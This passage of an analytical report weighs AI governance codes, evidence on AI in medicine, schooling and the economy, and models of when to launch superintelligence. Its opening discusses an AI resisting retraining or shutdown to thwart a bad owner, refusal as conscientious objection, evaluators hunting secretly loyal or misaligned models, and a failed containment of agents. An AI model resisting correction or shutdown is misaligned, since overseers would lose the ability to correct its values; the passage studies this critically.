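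Two AI companies have published rules that deal with this problem. In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide the models it develops from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The draft also bans certain actions, so it does not require models to obey every order (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

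Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. That month Amodei described such a constitution as a set of "values and principles that the model reads and keeps in mind" during training, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The constitution also gives human oversight a very high priority for now, but it relies more on the model's own judgement. Claude may refuse an order it considers seriously wrong, even one from Anthropic, as a conscientious objector would. But it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to stop people from correcting it or shutting it down.

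Both companies therefore want models that people can switch off, and Anthropic's rules depend on the difference between refusing and resisting. A soldier can refuse an order by putting down his rifle, without seizing power by arresting his general. Because refusal leaves people in control, it is a weak defence against whoever controls the training. A government or company that wanted a more obedient Claude could retrain it or use another model, as the Pentagon could when Anthropic refused its terms.

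To stop such an owner, an AI system would have to resist retraining. People fear the same behavior from a misaligned system, and they would have no reliable way to tell whether the AI was resisting to defend democracy or to protect itself. If the AI was mistaken about its values, people might never be able to correct them.

The phrase "human control" also doesn't specify which humans should have it. A model that stops whenever an authorised person tells it to would offer little protection against a president who had dismissed all the other authorised people. Forethought's idea of requiring approval from several people, ideally in different institutions, would help, but it would also slow down legitimate orders, and armies under time pressure would want to drop it.

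### A few developers or many

Governments can watch three AI developers much more easily than 50. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident is about 6% with three developers and 64% with 50. However, a secret plot by one developer is more likely to be noticed when there are many others. If each rival has an independent 50% chance of noticing, two rivals would both miss the plot 25% of the time, while at least one of 49 would almost certainly notice it. But with 50 developers, there would also be more who might plot, and criminals would have more places to steal a model from.

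In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson warns that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions, unless people strengthen the local foundations of those institutions.

Acemoglu wants companies to limit AI models to clearly defined areas, such as legal work, and give them simpler targets that are harder to cheat. Gans objects that such limits would slow discovery and put experiments "in the hands of the few". He would rather deal with problems as they arise, and he is optimistic because people have learned to live with other people's faults. His approach makes sense for mistakes that people can survive and correct, but it would not work for an engineered plague or a permanent dictatorship. It may therefore be reasonable to restrict a few dangerous abilities while leaving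 most uses of AI open.

The number of organisations that build the most capable AI can also differ from the number that inspect it. The evaluators Amodei proposes would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting such evaluators. With access to a company's training methods as well as its finished models, they could look for misaligned systems and for systems that an executive has secretly made loyal to himself. Such inspection is one of the few precautions that reduce both the danger from people and the danger from AI. But a company that invites evaluators can also send them away, so they would offer more protection if governments required companies to admit them, as Amodei proposes.

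## How AI could cure disease and raise living standards

People might accept some of these dangers if AI also cured most diseases and ended poverty. Two of the best-known essays predicting something like this are by men who earn their living from AI, so their arguments need checking against clinical trials and economic data.

### Andreessen and Amodei

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his investment firm a16z published in June 2023, starts from the finding that more intelligent people tend to do better at almost everything, including staying healthy and settling conflicts. People also used their intelligence to develop medicine, engineering and electricity. He argues that all of this should improve if AI adds to everyone's intelligence. Prakash (2023) quotes his promise that every child will have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely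 knowledgeable".

The optimists' argument works better for medicine than for personal success, so medicine is the better test of it. A new vaccine helps people without taking anything from anyone else. But a clever applicant gets a job partly because the other applicants are less clever, and if AI made them all cleverer, there would still be only one job.

Andreessen tells readers to be suspicious of people who are paid to warn about AI. By the same rule, they should be suspicious of his praise for it, because he is an investor who ends by saying that he and his firm are thrilled to back as many AI builders as they can.

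Amodei makes a more exact prediction in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects biology to advance as much in the 5 to 10 years after such AI arrives as it would in 50 to 100 years with human scientists alone. That could mean preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. Amodei heads an AI company, so he too would profit if people believed him.

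Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

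The CRISPR example looks more convincing in hindsight than it would have at the time. Bacteria contain thousands of obscure mechanisms, and nobody in 1990 could tell which would matter. A million copies of an AI could investigate them all, but somebody would still have to run the experiments.

### What intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei accepts this, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He compares it to pilots in an air force with too few planes, where recruiting more pilots would not help.

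Some delays come from the physical world. Cells take days to grow however intelligent the researcher is, and one experiment often has to finish before anyone can plan the next. Missing data can also slow progress. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do no better until somebody built a larger accelerator. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. Even a superintelligent AI could not get around physical laws such as the speed of light.

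People also cause delays. The law requires clinical trials, patients refuse treatments they distrust, and governments are slow to change. Amodei thinks some of these obstacles do more harm than good, but he assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect them. An AI that broke the law to cure people sooner would be overruling the people it helped.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for example by replacing slow animal tests with tests on cells. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks each addition to intelligence brings a smaller benefit than the last. If the benefits don't shrink in this way, progress could be faster than he predicts, though AI still couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

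Mathematics has almost none of these limits, and AI has already made major discoveries there. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. This statement about the limits of efficient calculation had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The same month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

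These proofs show that AI can discover things people failed to find, but they are weaker evidence about what it can do in medicine. A computer can check many proofs without any experiment, and a wrong proof harms nobody. A new drug has to be tested on people, some of whom may be hurt, and doctors have to wait to see its effects.

### One drug from idea to patient

Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. The company used AI both to choose the protein that the drug targets and to design the molecule (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

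| Stage | What happened with rentosertib | Does AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the body | AI ranked a protein called TNIK as a leading candidate | Yes |
| Designing and selecting a molecule | AI generated and improved the design, and chemists made and tested versions of it | Yes |
| Phase I: is it safe in people? | Completed | Hardly |
| Phase II: does it seem to work? | 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks | Hardly |
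| Phase III: does it work in a larger group? | 320 patients are due to take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks | Hardly |
| Approval, manufacture and sale | Not yet reached | Little so far |

Insilico reports that its projects take 12 to 18 months on average to produce a candidate drug, compared with a usual 2.5 to 4 years. By the company's own figures, AI saves one to three years. BioWorld reported the drug's move into Phase II in July 2023, and Phase III began in July 2026. Each patient in the new trial takes the drug or placebo for a year, so the trial cannot finish before mid-2027, at least four years after Phase II began. Insilico also saved time without AI by skipping Phase IIb in China and going straight to Phase III, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*.

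The early results are encouraging for a disease that normally only gets worse. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on the placebo lost 20 millilitres. But the 71 patients were divided among four groups, so each average comes from about 18 people, and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. The investigators called for longer trials with more varied patients, according to AJMC. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own scientists wrote that AI drug discovery had not yet had its "first big win".

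Other AI-discovered drugs show a similar pattern. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of them passed Phase I, a higher rate than usual. About 40% passed Phase II, which is roughly normal, though few had got that far. Phase I mostly tests whether a drug is safe, while Phase II begins to test whether it works. AI may therefore be good at designing safe molecules but not yet better than existing methods at understanding disease.

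### Instant discovery would save only a third of the time

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with four years of discovery and eight years of testing and approval. If AI made discovery instant:

12 − 4 = 8 years, a reduction of 4/12, or one third

Even if AI made drug discovery instantaneous, testing and approval would still take eight of the 12 years, and people with a fatal disease would have to wait at least that long. Halving the time for testing and approval would save the same four years, with no help from AI in discovery.

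Despite this, Amodei could still be right, because AI could increase the number of drugs that arrive each year without shortening the time each one takes. If AI let companies start work on ten times as many drugs now, ten times as many could arrive in eight years, but companies would need enough patients, doctors and money to run ten times as many trials. AI could also help by picking better drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI reduced that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines.

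Amodei thinks drug testing could become much quicker. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. In a simple comparison of two averages, testing a drug that works three times as well takes only about a ninth as many patients. He points out that mRNA vaccines against COVID won approval in nine months, and he expects drugs that work very well to take about a year from start to finish.

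The vaccines had advantages that most drugs lack. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was spreading so fast that researchers soon saw who caught it. However good a drug is, researchers need five years to find a side effect that takes five years to appear. Amodei acknowledges a similar problem with drugs against ageing, which would have to be tested over decades unless scientists found reliable early signs of slower ageing.

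### Breast screening in Sweden

AI can improve health without inventing anything. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial, which enrolled almost 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022, compared this with a system in which AI gave every scan a risk score. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

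*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results. The most important measure was how many women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, which usually means that the scan missed something or that the tumour grew quickly. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. If that difference is real, AI prevents about one such case for every 4,800 women screened. It could also be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from 35% fewer cases to 18% more. The trial did show that AI was not meaningfully worse, which was all it was designed to test.

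Breast cancer screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the false alarm rate was the same. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, which matters because breast radiologists are scarce.

These are good results, but they do not show that fewer women died. Some of the additional cancers might never have become dangerous, so finding them could lead to unnecessary treatment. The AI in this trial only read images, so this benefit does not depend on building superintelligence.

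### A second opinion in Nairobi

General-purpose AI has had a harder test in Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of training see many patients without a doctor's help. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checked their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how one officer, Vyonne Njeri, was about to treat a feverish baby for a cold when the tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, which turned out to be caused by a heart defect.

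In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed, meaning for example that the patient died or still had symptoms, in 2.2% of cases with AI and 2.0% without it.

Michigan Public nevertheless reports a 23% decrease in failures, a figure adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. One clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others, so the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. After the adjustment, the plausible range still runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, and the trial did not establish any benefit to patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000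 people to detect a meaningful difference, because few patients in ordinary clinics do badly.

However, experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis and the treatment plan if the officer had used the AI tool. The tool cost four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents that patients in the AI group saved on antibiotics.

The officers often disregarded good advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it completely in only about 20% of cases. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases. This is the opposite problem from leaders approving whatever an AI recommends, and a more intelligent model would not necessarily solve it.

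The trial probably understates what AI could do elsewhere. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so they had less room to improve than staff in worse clinics. The trial also used GPT-4o, which is old by the standards of late 2026. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford University doctor who was not involved in the trial, thinks the largest benefit may be that AI lets more people see a clinician at all, which the trial did not measure.

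### The infinitely patient tutor

The evidence for Andreessen's promise about tutors is mixed. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a version that used teachers' guidance to give hints instead of answers, and a third group with only their books and notes.

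During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than pupils with only books, and those with the tutor did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, the pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had used only books, apparently because they had been copying answers. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the book group.

The trial covered only four sessions at one school, using AI from 2023, so a better AI tutor used for years might do far more. But it shows why a child's homework marks are a poor measure of what AI has taught her.

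### Data centres and GDP

If AI were already raising living standards much, the gains should appear in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, but the estimated effects so far are small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the money goes on imported equipment, which does not count towards GDP. Share prices have also risen with the boom, encouraging people to spend more, and together the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6%.

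Hardly any of this is the benefit Andreessen and Amodei had in mind. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI ever cures anyone. Better living standards depend on productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. Furman believes AI has begun to raise it, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his estimates. In *What If?*, he also warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small effects, partly because economists fitted it to data from calm periods.

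Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports Furman's guess that AI has added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019. Furman expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to around 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. After 20 years, output per hour would be 35% higher at 1.5% growth, 64% higher at 2.5%, and almost seven times as high at 10%. Growth at the rate Furman expects would make Americans considerably richer, but it would not abolish poverty.

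Economists disagree about whether a larger rise has begun. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the case that it has, based on a doubling of productivity growth in 2025. On this view, productivity follows a J-curve, falling while companies learn to use a new technology and rising later. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, argues that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of chatbots. It also finds that most companies use AI little or not at all. Today's figures are therefore weak evidence against large gains later.

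### More code, not much more software

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, so their work may show what will happen elsewhere. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

This could follow the same arithmetic as drug development. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase). The total work falls to 77% of what it was (64% + 36%/2.8), so a team can release 30% more programs. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and persuade somebody to use it. The extra code may also be less valuable, since programmers will write things that were not worth the effort before.

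This limit will loosen if AI also takes over checking and planning, but the limit on downloads may not, because people have limited time to try new software.

### Jobs so far

Andreessen dismisses the fear of mass unemployment as resting on the "Lump of Labor Fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. When machines make goods cheaper, he argues, customers spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs making them. Workers who use better machines also produce more, so employers compete to hire them and wages rise.

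So far, the US figures fit his view better than they fit predictions of collapse. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off more than 1.5 million people a month in total. Goldman also estimates that there are 319,000 more construction jobs connected to data centres than the trend would predict, though people laid off from work such as graphic design are unlikely to get them.

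The count of layoffs could overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that large technology companies had hired too many people during and after the pandemic and were using AI as an excuse to lay them off. But the count would miss companies that stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off. Furman sees signs of disruption among young workers and in particular industries, but not yet across the economy.

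Past technologies left plenty of work that only people could do. Andreessen predicts that if AI did all of that work too, prices would fall, spending would rise and the result would be a "material utopia". He also predicts ever higher wages, which is puzzling, because an employer would have no reason to pay someone for work that AI did better and more cheaply. People would need some other income to buy even very cheap goods.

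### Who would get the gains

An economy can grow while most people get poorer. Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year and pays 60% of it in wages. AI then doubles output to $200 billion, but the share paid in wages falls to 25%. Total wages fall from $60 billion to $50 billion, while the income of those who own companies, land and machines rises from $40 billion to $150 billion. The owners would also gain influence over people whose work they no longer needed.

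Andreessen replies that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, so companies compete to lower prices until everyone can afford it, and customers "capture most of the generated value". There is considerable historical evidence for this. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations and that nearly all the rest had gone to consumers. Chatbots are already free for many uses, and Penda's clinics could get AI advice for four cents a patient.

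But people are workers as well as customers. A translator might save $20 a month by using AI to do her accounts, but lose a salary of $4,000 a month because AI can also translate. Competition between AI companies would make this worse for her by further reducing the price of machine translation. Her customers would gain, perhaps by more than she lost, but Andreessen's argument includes no way for any of that money to reach her.

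Competition also does little to lower the price of scarce resources. Data centres and ordinary buyers both need chips, electricity and land. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that demand from AI has raised the cost of memory chips and that buyers of consumer electronics are now paying more as a result. Brainard (2025), a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that the AI boom makes borrowing more expensive and crowds out investment in other industries. These costs may be temporary, but people are paying them before most of the benefits have arrived.

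Andreessen's main example is Tesla, which sold an expensive sports car to pay for the development of cheaper models. Twenty years after Elon Musk announced that plan, a new Tesla still costs many times the annual output per person in sub-Saharan Africa, which Amodei puts at about $2,000. Mobile phones are a better example for Andreessen because they reached most of the world's poor. AI software resembles phones more than cars, since another copy of an answer costs very little, but a cancer treatment that requires a hospital may, like a car, remain too expensive for many poor people.

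Wealth could also stay unequal even if everyone became richer. The blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that, once AI does all the work, nobody can get ahead by working hard or starting a business. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so everyone's savings would grow at the same rate. If savings grew a hundredfold, $10,000 would become $1 million and $10 million would become $1 billion, so the richer person would still have a thousand times as much. Someone with no savings would still have none and would depend on donations or on money the government raised in taxes.

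Amodei is less confident about inequality than about curing disease. Corruption and weak government keep many countries poor, and he doubts that intelligence can overcome these as easily as it can solve biological problems. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but only if companies and rich governments work at it. He would consider it a terrible moral failure if they did not.

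He takes hope from smallpox, which a worldwide public campaign eliminated in the 1970s. Edward Jenner had tested a vaccine against it in 1796.

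## Whether AI would make humanity safer, and what waiting costs

The strongest version of the claim that AI will save people is that humanity is more likely to survive with advanced AI than without it. Curing a disease would be welcome, but it would not save the species, which survived smallpox for thousands of years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that a superintelligence that shared human aims could counter new bioweapons, help governments avoid wars and warn them of the likely results of their decisions.

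### How large the other dangers are

This protection is worth more if other catastrophes are likely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century was about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. If he is right, an AI that eliminated the other three dangers would remove about 3.5 percentage points of risk while adding 10.

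*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs a danger that builds up every year against one that people face once, when they launch a superintelligence. In this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. Ord's three other dangers add up to about 0.035% a year, so waiting a year would be worthwhile even if it only lowered AI's risk from 10% to 9.9%. Binder was still surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, for example if the other dangers were much larger than Ord thought or if safety research had stalled.

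AI can do less about dangers that persist because people disagree. It might design better batteries, but governments already know that burning less coal would slow climate change, and many countries still burn it. AI might make arms treaties easier to verify by checking satellite images for hidden missiles. But a country that can find its rival's missiles can also attack them, and the false report about the Chinese ship shows that AI can bring countries closer to war by mistake.

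### Finding and repairing software flaws

In computer security, attackers and defenders both look for flaws in programs. Defenders can search their own code before they release it, and installing a repair shuts out every attacker who knows no other way in. But an attacker needs only one flaw that everyone else missed, or one computer whose owner has not installed the repair.

AI is now good at helping defenders find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. In April 2026, Mozilla reported that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos had found. An older Claude model had found 22 for a previous release.

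Software flaws take longer to repair than to find. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found had not yet been repaired. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. The repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can already exploit most of the known flaws in the ExploitGym test.

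Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws in the software that hospitals use, and attackers get an equally good model six months later. If the software's makers repair 20 flaws a week, about 480 will still be open when the attackers get the model. If they repair 40 a week, they will finish just in time. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to selected defenders first therefore makes sense, but it helps only those who can use the time. Browser makers can, but a small water company with 15-year-old software and no security staff probably can't, so attackers are likely to gain first there. Defenders may have the advantage in the long run, because a program contains a limited number of flaws, but only if programmers and their AI systems don't add new ones as quickly as they repair old ones.

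### Why defence against pandemics is slower

Protection against a new disease cannot reach eight billion people overnight. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the public did not get it until December. Faster design would have saved at most two days, because the rest of the time went on trials and manufacturing. Someone who wants to spread a disease doesn't need a regulator's approval. Attackers do have to do physical work, which probably held back the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, but skilled biologists may need help only with the design.

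The most promising defences work before anyone has identified the virus. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to make dangerous sequences. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar viruses in sewage, and AI could help them recognise one. If infections double every three days, an outbreak noticed 15 days earlier will have infected only 1/32 as many people. Air filters and good masks work against almost any airborne germ. These defences must be paid for even when nobody is ill, and little of this work requires superintelligence.

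Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply when AI first approaches human ability, they will probably rise. New weapons could spread quickly, while new medicines would still have to go through trials and reach patients. AI could therefore make people less safe for some years even if it eventually made them much safer. Bostrom treats this as a reason to get through the dangerous period quickly, but it is also a reason to build the filters and the sewage monitoring before that period begins.

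### What a year's delay costs

If AI could save lives, people will die while they wait for it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose AI would end all these deaths. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives, and it saves enough lives to make up for this if it reduces the risk of extinction by:

60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

This calculation makes several assumptions:

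- AI prevents every death, from old age and accidents as well as disease, and a year's delay in AI delays this by exactly a year.
- Extinction means that everyone dies at once, and only people alive today count.
- Each death is equally bad, whether the person is nine or 90.
- The delay has no other effects, such as giving a more reckless country the lead.
- The AI would otherwise have worked. If it has a 20% chance of killing everyone, only 80% of those who die during the delay would have been saved by launching sooner, and the threshold falls to 0.6 points.

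The answer changes greatly if AI saves fewer people or if future generations count.

| Assumption | Lives that a year's delay costs | Lives that extinction costs | Cut in extinction risk that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths, and only people now alive count | 60 million | 8 billion | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 8 billion | 0.075 points |
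| AI prevents all deaths, and 80 billion future people also count | 60 million | 88 billion | 0.07 points |
| AI prevents all deaths, and 10 million billion future people also count | 60 million | 10 million billion | 0.0000006 points |

The last row uses an older estimate by Bostrom of how many people could still live on Earth. For anyone who accepts it, almost any improvement in safety justifies waiting.

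Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, does not think such numbers settle the question. He argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over millions of years, and that people would laugh at such a forecast in a debate about housing. He also argues that an AI that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, would survive and might build its own civilisation. On this view, the loss would be eight billion people, which is terrible but can be weighed against the lives AI might save. This argument persuades only those who think a machine civilisation could be a good replacement for human descendants. Many people would still care about their own descendants, and nobody knows whether the machines would be conscious.

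Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgements fit the simple calculation, in which a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 7.5 points. He favours speed mainly because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes and lifts became safer through use, and that AI is becoming safer in the same way. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, this kind of learning is impossible if an accident kills everyone.

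### Jones: how much risk for how much growth

AI could also make people richer, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones includes this in his calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People should continue as long as:

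yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. With a yearly risk of 1%, the left side is 1% × 6 = 6%. This is less than 10%, so people should start. As they get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk were 2%, the left side would be 12% and they should never start.

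How long they should use AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. In this second case, no amount of wealth could raise well-being above 7 on Jones's scale, and an average American is already at 6.

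Jones's second model treats the risk as a single gamble. The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of total well-being without AI to total well-being with it. He assumes that without AI, growth would be 2% a year and life expectancy would be 100 years.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
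|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, longer lives justify far more risk than infinite wealth does. Someone who already has everything she wants gains almost nothing from more money, but she still gains from more years of life, which are also what extinction would take from her.

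In Jones's model, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen life, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more. If AI does lengthen life, the acceptable risk rises, to above 90% in one example, because every later generation would live longer too. That result depends on the assumption that people would never learn to live longer without taking the gamble. If slower research would produce the same medicine 100 years later, refusing the gamble would mean 100 years of shorter lives, while extinction would still destroy the whole future.

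Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up" and offers the model as a way to see what matters. He leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include it, and after correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that a pause was best in some cases. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* says it is "a big if" whether society can make a collective decision about AI at all. Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider the first worse, since in the second the surviving 90% could mourn the dead and rebuild.

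### Bostrom: a risky operation

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation isn't safe, because everyone now alive will die anyway, at a rate of about 170,000 people a day. He considers only people who exist today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that superintelligence could keep them all as healthy as 20-year-olds, whose death rate corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once is then better for their life expectancy than never launching if:

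(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true of any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People could also launch later, so Bostrom next assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. He adds the years people can expect to live before the launch to those they can expect afterwards, allowing for the chance that they die first or that the launch kills them. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

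(death rate before launch − death rate after) / (death rate before launch + rate of safety progress)

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

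Bostrom's own table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years instead of 31, a misprint that a reader found by recalculating it. In the top row, people should launch superintelligence at once despite a 50% chance of extinction, because safety improves so slowly that they would die waiting.

The waits are short partly because Bostrom sets the death rate before launch at 2.5% a year. This gives the correct average of 40 remaining years of life, but it is more than three times the actual rate of about 0.75%. Most people are young and will not die soon, so far fewer people would die in the first years of waiting than he assumes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, putting 0.75% in the formula means launching when the risk reaches 6%, which lengthens the wait from eight months to about 11 years. The wait would be slightly shorter in practice, because the death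 rate of today's population would rise as it aged.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can study the system itself. He advises building it quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before wide use, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This requires developers to keep a finished superintelligence contained while they study it, and OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents in July 2026. Bostrom adds that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone for longer would lose its lead. A pause imposed by governments could last longer, but he fears that it would push the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. He also says his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

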